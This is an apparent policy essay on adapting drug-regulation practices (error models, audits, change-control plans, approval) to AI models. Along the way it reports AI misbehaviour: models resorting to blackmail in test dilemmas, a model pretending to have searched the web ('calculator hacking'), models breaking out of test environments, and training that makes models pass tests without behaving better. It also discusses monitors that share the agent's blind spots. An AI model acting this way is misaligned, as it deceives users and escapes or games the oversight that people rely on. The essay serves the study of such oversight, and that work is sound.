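Fixed criteria are more informative for drugs than for AI models because a drug doesn't change during testing. An AI developer can retrain a model until it passes, and the result may then be weak evidence of how the model behaves outside the tests.

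*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that put models in fictional dilemmas where they could reach a goal by unethical means, such as blackmail. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well reduced the rate to 15%. Training on answers that also explained the ethical reasoning reduced it to 3%, and a larger set of such answers reduced it to about 1%.

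Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, even though a developer with a pass mark of 2% could have declared success on the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

The researchers trained the model on a very different kind of data, conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. A much smaller set of these conversations improved the test score just as much and gave better results in the audit.

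Lindsey writes that alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developer intends, "often generalizes poorly". *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes one exception. AI agents developed training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The agents optimised for several public tests at once, and their best methods also worked in longer audits, on larger models and on a test the agents had not used.

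An assurance case should state which tests influenced training and set a separate pass mark for tests that did not. Annex 22 bars developers from ever seeing the test data. This helps, but it would not have caught the problem Kutasov and colleagues found, because their training dilemmas were new ones that only resembled the test.

### An error model from past releases

The error model for Simcyp is based on pairs of predicted and measured drug interactions, which EMA calls the qualification matrix. For an AI system, each pair would be the rate of a given misbehaviour in pre-release tests and the rate the developer later observed in use. With enough pairs, a developer could estimate a margin of error for the next prediction.

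Williams and colleagues have come closest to building one, with 60 pairs covering 20 kinds of misbehaviour in three releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate. When a rate changed by at least half from one model to the next, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. On the kinds of misbehaviour where comparison was possible, it was right 92% of the time, against 54% for OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts.

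The largest error for GPT-5.4 was much worse. The team predicted that 1.7 in 100,000 replies would involve "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The observed rate was 35.2 in 100,000, about 21 times the predicted rate. Unlike Simcyp's typical error, this made the model look safer than it was.

The team traced most of its largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real product. Without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. OpenAI has since fixed a suspected cause, which should improve future forecasts. However, the old pairs come from a method the company no longer uses, much as EMA's error figures are for version 19 of Simcyp.

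An outside group can try the same approach with public conversations. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that 95% of predictions based on WildChat, a public collection of chats, were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the observed rate. The equivalent factor for Simcyp's predictions of competitive inhibition is about 1.4, ignoring their small bias.

Those figures are enough for a rough error model. If the errors are unbiased and follow a normal distribution on the logarithmic scale, their standard deviation is 1.04/1.96 = 0.53 orders of magnitude. To have less than a 5% chance of exceeding a limit, the prediction must lie 1.645 standard deviations below it:

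10^(1.645 × 0.53) ≈ 7.5

To meet a limit of 10 failures per 100,000 conversations, a model's predicted rate would have to be below about 1.3 per 100,000. Even a margin this wide is useful, because an auditor could use it to reject a model with a predicted rate of 3 per 100,000, which would otherwise look safe. Predictions from recent private conversations are more accurate than those from WildChat, with an average error of 1.75-fold instead of 2.44-fold.

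Simcyp's error model is easier to trust because it draws on 220 clinical studies, while the 60 AI pairs come from three similar models made by one company. Covering 20 kinds of misbehaviour for each model will not help much if the next model differs from all three in some way.

EMA could also justify pooling data across enzymes by their shared mechanism. Nobody has shown that sexual content and lying about tool use have a common cause, so a good record on one is weak evidence about the other. The matrix can also only contain misbehaviour that happens often enough to be counted, so it will have no pairs for a catastrophe that has never occurred.

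The matrix also leaves out models that developers held back. If a company cancels a release because of bad test results, nobody finds out whether the tests were right, just as nobody finds out whether a prediction was right when it replaces a drug trial.

Several developers could fix some of this by contributing pairs in a common format that records the test environment, the amount of use, the grading method and whether the test influenced training. Training on a test can lower the test result without lowering the rate in use, so whoever maintains an AI matrix should separate the pairs whose test influenced training from the rest. EMA similarly excluded the studies used to fit Simcyp from its analysis.

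### Can interpretability supply the missing mechanism?

More pairs would still not justify predictions about conditions unlike any in the matrix. Simcyp's equations justify extrapolating from strong inhibitors to weak ones, but there are no such equations for a language model's behaviour, and the same training can lead to different results.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which two models received identical alignment training but adopted different values, depending on which documents about intended behaviour they had been trained on beforehand. The bioreactor's growth and death rates posed the same problem.

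Interpretability research, which studies how a neural network works internally, might one day supply a mechanism, but two leading teams have moved away from that goal for now. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the team long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully but now concentrates on detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted actions.

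Investigations and monitors that use a model's internal activity can both provide evidence for an assurance case. If an agent deletes the wrong files, an investigation may show whether it misunderstood the request or ignored it, which would need different remedies. A monitor could also catch problems that the agent's written reasoning doesn't reveal. But like the soft sensors in drug factories, a monitor fitted to examples is another learned component, so developers have to validate it and define where it applies. It also does not predict how the model will behave in a new situation.

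For now, it is more practical to look for a mechanism outside the model. An agent that has no password for the customer database can't delete it, however badly its training generalised. Engineers can analyse access rights and approval steps as they would any other software. Barrett and colleagues took this approach when they widened the system in their assurance case from the coding agent to the whole process of developing the robots.

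Outside controls can also reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose tests show that an agent attempts a forbidden action in at most 1 in 1,000 tasks and a separate monitor misses at most 1 in 1,000 attempts. If the two failures are independent, a forbidden action gets past the monitor in at most about one in a million tasks. Each part takes about 3,000 trials to test, compared with three million for the whole system.

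Independence is the weak point, as it was in Hovione's drying system. A monitor built on the same AI model as the agent may approve the same actions that the agent wrongly treats as acceptable. If the monitor misses half of the agent's real attempts, a forbidden action gets through once in 2,000 tasks. The monitor's test should therefore include attempts that agents made on their own as well as ones that testers staged.

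The access controls need testing too. In the three incidents Anthropic reported, the models reached the internet because an outside company's test environment was misconfigured. An assurance case that relies on an agent having no internet access needs evidence from the running system that the connection is closed.

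## Which practices carry over to audits and the control of updates

A developer who writes an assurance case usually also picks the tests and reports the results. The case can go out of date quickly, because the next update may open a connection that was closed when the developer wrote the case. Someone outside the company has to check the evidence, and someone has to decide which updates require another check. Drug and process regulators have rules for both, while AI companies have so far done most of this voluntarily.

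### Who tests advanced AI systems, and under what law

In the United States, outside testing of the most capable ("frontier") models is voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026, summarised in EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026), calls on the government to work with companies on security. In August the White House reviewed the resulting testing framework with four AI companies. A company may submit a model for government testing up to 30 days before public release (Goryachev, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, 2026).

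On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on safety controls. Under the accord, each developer of frontier models should have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives everyone's reports. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no legal duties and that Trump said AI firms should police themselves.

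Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has had binding powers to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, obtain access to the models for evaluation and order corrective measures. It can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor (2026)). A company can be fined just for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web. The developers' obligations had applied for a year before then, but the Commission could not enforce them, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

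The AI Office may not have enough people to use these powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for general-purpose models by 2030.

The EU's AI Act also sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which do sensitive jobs such as triaging emergency patients. National authorities supervise most systems other than general-purpose models, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). An amendment postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). Drug regulators' methods work best for systems with one limited job, like the hospital's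 triage model, but the AI Act's main rules for those systems will now take effect last.

### What a frontier audit would cover

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessors work from public information and public products. When a developer grants more access, it does so by private contract and can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

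Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. They recommend level 1, which matches the best current practice, for all frontier developers, and say the leading developers should reach level 2 soon. At level 2, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on what the company tells them and examine the whole company. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at level 3 or 4.

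Auditors have good reason to examine the whole company, because a model can cause harm before release. According to Mascellino, Anthropic has now reported four break-ins by Claude models from test environments, and Meta and OpenAI have reported incidents of their own. An auditor who tested only the finished products would have missed the faults in those environments.

Brundage and colleagues also want each audit finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. Similarly, an emission model is no longer valid when a plant operates outside the tested range.

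### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for mandatory tests of four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026)). Anthropic proposed fines that would be tied to worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations, according to Quartz (2026).

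In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law he outlines would require risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, and evaluators who work inside the labs with the same kind of access as employees. The government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei writes that the White House accord advocates similar steps, although the accord does not require external auditors to work inside the company.

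Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". Capture means that regulation ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control, for example by imposing costs that smaller rivals can't afford. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had raised a related concern about Amodei's first essay. Karpf agrees that competition for money makes AI more dangerous but doubts that the industry should regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

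Anthropic's interest is a reason to examine the plan's details, but it doesn't show that outside testing is a bad idea. A fixed testing cost is a bigger burden for a small company, so a law could exempt developers whose models are well behind the frontier. The bigger danger is that evaluators depend on the company they evaluate. An embedded evaluator sees more than a visitor but may come to identify with the company's staff or want the contract renewed. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial ties, that people wait before moving between a lab and an auditor, and that a separate body supervise the auditors. A law with these safeguards would be hard to dismiss as regulatory capture.

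### Test data that developers never see

Europe's draft Annex 22 would bar a model's developers from its test data but let their company hold the data. For frontier AI, an outside body could write and keep the tests.

The nearest working example is Fibresolve, a software medical device that examines chest scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes Fibresolve's test set of 300 patients, none of whom was in the training data. The developers did not know the patients' diagnoses when the model scored the scans.

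An auditor's questions are harder to keep secret with a frontier model because it usually runs on the developer's own servers, where the developer could record every question. An auditor can demand a sealed copy of the model, forbid recording by contract, or use each question only once.

Writing new tasks for each model is the safest option, but it takes a lot of work. Suppose an auditor uses 3,000 new tasks per model, enough to bound the failure rate at 1 in 1,000 if the model fails none of them. Four models would need 12,000 tasks. If each takes an hour to write and check, that is more than six years of work for one person. The auditor could save time by writing new tasks only for the most dangerous abilities and reusing the rest.

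### A right to inspect code and records

Medicines inspectors can visit a factory and ask for the code and test records behind a process model. The closest equivalent for frontier AI is the European Commission's new right to obtain documents and access models.

Inspectors would learn more from a model's test and approval records than from its weights, because nobody can predict a large network's behaviour by reading its weights. The useful records are a complete list of test runs (including failed ones), a record of which tests influenced training, and the messages in which managers approved the release. Inspectors should also run their own tests on the model, with and without its safeguards.

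Companies will object that wider access increases the risk of theft. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few auditors, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. This arrangement protects the secrets but increases demand for experts, who are already scarce.

### How medical AI can change without a new review

Under a maintenance protocol for a European process model, a company sorts future changes by severity. The FDA has a similar arrangement for medical devices, called the **predetermined change control plan**. The manufacturer describes the changes it plans to make and how it will test them, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Once the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again.

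The current guidance for AI devices is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan has three parts:

- The **description of modifications** lists each change and the performance the device should have afterwards.
- The **modification protocol** sets out the data, the retraining method, the tests and the pass marks.
- The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

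The plan is optional and covers only changes that would otherwise need a new application. FDA officials explained at a January 2025 webinar that a manufacturer can record a change and go ahead with it if the change is in the plan and the manufacturer followed the planned methods and met the performance criteria. Otherwise, the manufacturer will usually have to submit a new application.

In the previous version of its guidance, from December 2024, the FDA warned that a device departing from its plan would generally count as adulterated and misbranded, so the agency could seek to have it seized.

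A typical planned change is retraining on more data from the same kind of patients. The 2024 text also covered models that retrain themselves automatically, which Annex 22 would exclude from critical uses. According to the FDA Group, a consultancy, the changes that the FDA's 2024 draft for all devices treats as generally unsuitable for a plan include a new intended use, a new patient population, a different operating principle and a fix for a safety problem. For most devices, a plan may include a change that significantly alters an existing risk but not one that may introduce a new risk (Ropes & Gray (2024)).

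Fibresolve shows how large a planned change can be. The first version used only the scan, and the second added another neural network, which also takes in the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. The company, IMVARIA, tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The old version found 34 of those 83, and the new one 37.

The plan allowed the new version to be up to 10 percentage points worse than the old one, a generous margin for a model that finds only 41% of cases. It also required sensitivity, the share of cases found, to be significantly above 30%, which was much stricter in practice. To pass a standard one-sided test at the 5% level, a model would have to find at least 33 of the 83 patients, only one fewer than the old version found. A fixed minimum like this also prevents a series of updates from each making the model slightly worse.

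One weakness of the test, though, is that IMVARIA had already used these 300 patients to validate the first version, so its staff knew how that version had performed on them. As with the vials under Annex 22, each reuse makes passing by chance more likely.

Experience with updating authorised models is still limited. By June 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning, but manufacturers generally lock them after authorisation, according to *AEGIS*. In Europe, the AI Act exempts changes from a new assessment if the provider defined them at the first one. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be. A proposed reform of Europe's device rules would add change control plans. Their main limit, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, is that a manufacturer can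 include only changes it can foresee.

A frontier developer faces a more severe version of the same problem, because it can't list in advance everything a new training run will change. A company that uses a model for one job can plan its updates much more easily.

### A sample protocol for an AI agent

A hypothetical online shop uses an AI agent to read orders, talk to customers and pay refunds of up to €200, while staff handle larger refunds. An outside auditor has approved the agent for this use. The shop and the auditor then agree on how to treat each kind of update to the agent.

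| Change | Class | Checks before release | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt (the agent's standing instructions) with clearer wording | Minor | No forbidden refund in a fixed set of 3,000 cases | Shop; it records the change |
| Fine-tune (further training) on recent refund cases | Moderate | The fixed set, 1,000 fresh cases held by the auditor, and safety tests unrelated to refunds; then a week with 5% of customers | Shop, after the auditor confirms the results |
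| New tool that only looks up parcels | Moderate | As for a fine-tune, plus tests in which the tool returns false information or hidden instructions | Shop, after the auditor confirms the results |
| New tool that changes customers' bank details | Major | New assurance case and full review | Auditor |
| New base model | Major | New assurance case and full review | Auditor |

Four rules go with the table:

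1. The possible effect decides the class, not the size of the edit. A new prompt that raises the refund limit to €2,000 is a major change, even if it alters one number.
2. For a moderate change, the share of correct decisions must be no more than 2 percentage points below that of the version the auditor approved, with 95% confidence.
3. After five minor changes or six months, whichever comes first, the shop runs the moderate tests on the agent as it then stands.
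4. If the agent fails a test or pays a forbidden refund, the shop returns to the last version that passed and informs the auditor.

The two tools belong in different classes for the same reason that the FDA separates existing risks from new ones. False information from the parcel tool could lead the agent to issue a wrong refund, a mistake it could already make. The tool that changes bank details creates a new risk, because the agent could use it to send a customer's money to a thief.

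The 2-point limit needs enough cases to be meaningful. Suppose exactly one of the two versions, old or new, is right on 40 of the 1,000 fresh cases. The standard error of the difference between their scores is then about √40/1,000, or 0.63 percentage points. For 95% confidence, the shop adds 1.645 × 0.63, or about 1 point, to the observed loss. The new version therefore passes only if it scores less than about 1 point below the old one.

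The third rule deals with changes that are harmless individually but harmful in combination. The European Medicines Agency similarly asks companies to assess each process model on its own and then together with the other models and controls. The rule also limits the damage if staff gradually adjust the prompt to suit the 3,000 fixed cases.

The fine-tune is the hardest change to classify. Training on refund cases may affect how the agent behaves in other cases, so the protocol includes safety tests unrelated to refunds. A cautious auditor could still classify every fine-tune as a major change until the shop has a record of several that went well.

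The protocol also depends on the supplier of the base model. If the supplier changes the model without notice, the shop will be using an agent that nobody has reviewed. The shop therefore needs a contract that fixes the model version and requires the supplier to give enough warning before withdrawing it.

### Recurring tests against a trusted measure

An American plant must regularly check its emission model against measurements in the smokestack. The equivalent for the refund agent is to have experienced staff regularly review a sample of its cases without seeing its decisions.

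This works well for common errors. Suppose the agent normally gets 5% of cases wrong and a change doubles that rate to 10%. In a sample of 200 cases, staff would expect 10 errors before the change and 20 after it. If 16 or more errors trigger an investigation, the shop will detect the doubling about 84% of the time and will raise a false alarm in about 5% of normal samples. At five minutes a case, the review takes about 17 hours.

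For a failure that normally occurs once in 1,000 cases, the shop needs 10,000 cases to get the same expected numbers. Reviewing them would take more than 800 hours, or about 20 people working full-time for a week. The shop could review more of the riskiest cases, such as refunds close to the €200 limit, and fewer of the others.

OpenAI's comparison of predicted and observed misbehaviour is the closest example for a frontier model. Another AI model graded the conversations, so people should regularly grade a random sample of them to measure how often that model is wrong. For long pieces of work, such as a large computer program, even experts may disagree or miss a serious flaw, so there may be no quick and reliable measure.

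### Two and a half years against seven weeks

EMA took about two and a half years to qualify the first drug-simulation platform. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). At that rate, the company would release about 74 models in the time that qualification took.

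The comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem because the Simcyp procedure was the first of its kind, seven weeks is a short period, and some of the models may be closely related and could share much of their evidence. But even testing each model within the American window of up to 30 days would be hard to sustain. A developer that releases a model every 12 days and uses the full window has two or three models in testing at any time, and five such developers would have about 12.

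The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) identified this weakness in a proposal for mandatory tests by CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The rule's effectiveness would therefore depend on whether CAISI had enough staff to finish its tests on time.

Auditors can save time by separating what changes quickly from what changes slowly. Brundage and colleagues recommend periodic reviews of a company's management and safety culture, extra reviews after a new release or serious incident, and automated monitoring in between. An auditor who knows how a company trains and tests its models can focus on what is new in each one.

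Customers don't have to adopt every model the developer releases. The shop can skip three of four new models and pay for one full review. Skipping a release won't help if the old model has a security flaw, so the protocol should include a fast route for urgent fixes, with the full tests run afterward.

A rule can also slow the developer down. Amodei has proposed that developers wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, which would give evaluators two or three months. Whether that is enough depends on what they have to test, but a fixed wait at least lets them start before the model's successor is under way.

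### Should AI models need approval like drugs?

The wider question is whether developers should need government permission to release a frontier model, as drug companies do to sell a medicine. Under approval regulation, a company runs required tests and may sell the product only if the regulator accepts the results.

*Certified Safe* (2024) argues that the largest AI projects should need approval before large-scale training and again before release. It also recommends groundwork for governments to complete before they require approval. Amodei has compared AI with cars, aircraft and medicines, which all have binding safety rules because they can kill many people.

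In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell argue that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI poorly because the product is hard to define, the possible harms are deeply uncertain, harm can spread from one place to others, and many companies help build and run a system. They expect that better tests and experience with other AI rules could solve some of these problems.

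Their point about the product is the hardest to answer. A pill is the same in every pharmacy, but the refund agent becomes a different product when someone gives it access to bank details, even though the base model is unchanged. Regulators would learn little about that risk from approving the base model alone, but having to approve every use separately would overwhelm them.

The uncertainty about harm has narrowed since 2024. The test incidents show that models can break into real systems without being asked, so a regulator now has at least one serious harm to define and test for. Other feared harms, such as a lasting loss of control over AI, remain as hard to estimate as before.

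Governments have moved towards testing but not approval. After reports in May that the White House was considering tests before release, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, called this a recognition that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate" (Hardin, 2026, *White House working group on AI*). The September accord instead favoured self-regulation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

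The FRONTIER Act, a bill discussed in a Fortune commentary (2026), would have experts outside the labs judge whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. According to the commentary, the law would create a market for independent checks. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with only about five frontier labs, government testers could be faster than a new private industry.

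Approval already works reasonably well for AI that does a limited job, as the FDA's authorised devices show. For general-purpose models, regulators could sensibly start by requiring permission only for major changes, such as a much more capable base model or access to dangerous new tools, and letting companies make smaller changes under an agreed protocol.

Lawmakers would also have to decide what happens when the regulator misses its deadline. If the developer may then release the model, it benefits from supplying evidence late. If the developer must wait, it has a reason to supply good evidence early, but a slow regulator could delay a useful model for months. Drug companies generally have to wait. The same rule would suit the few AI changes that could cause a disaster, provided the regulator has enough staff to reach a decision.
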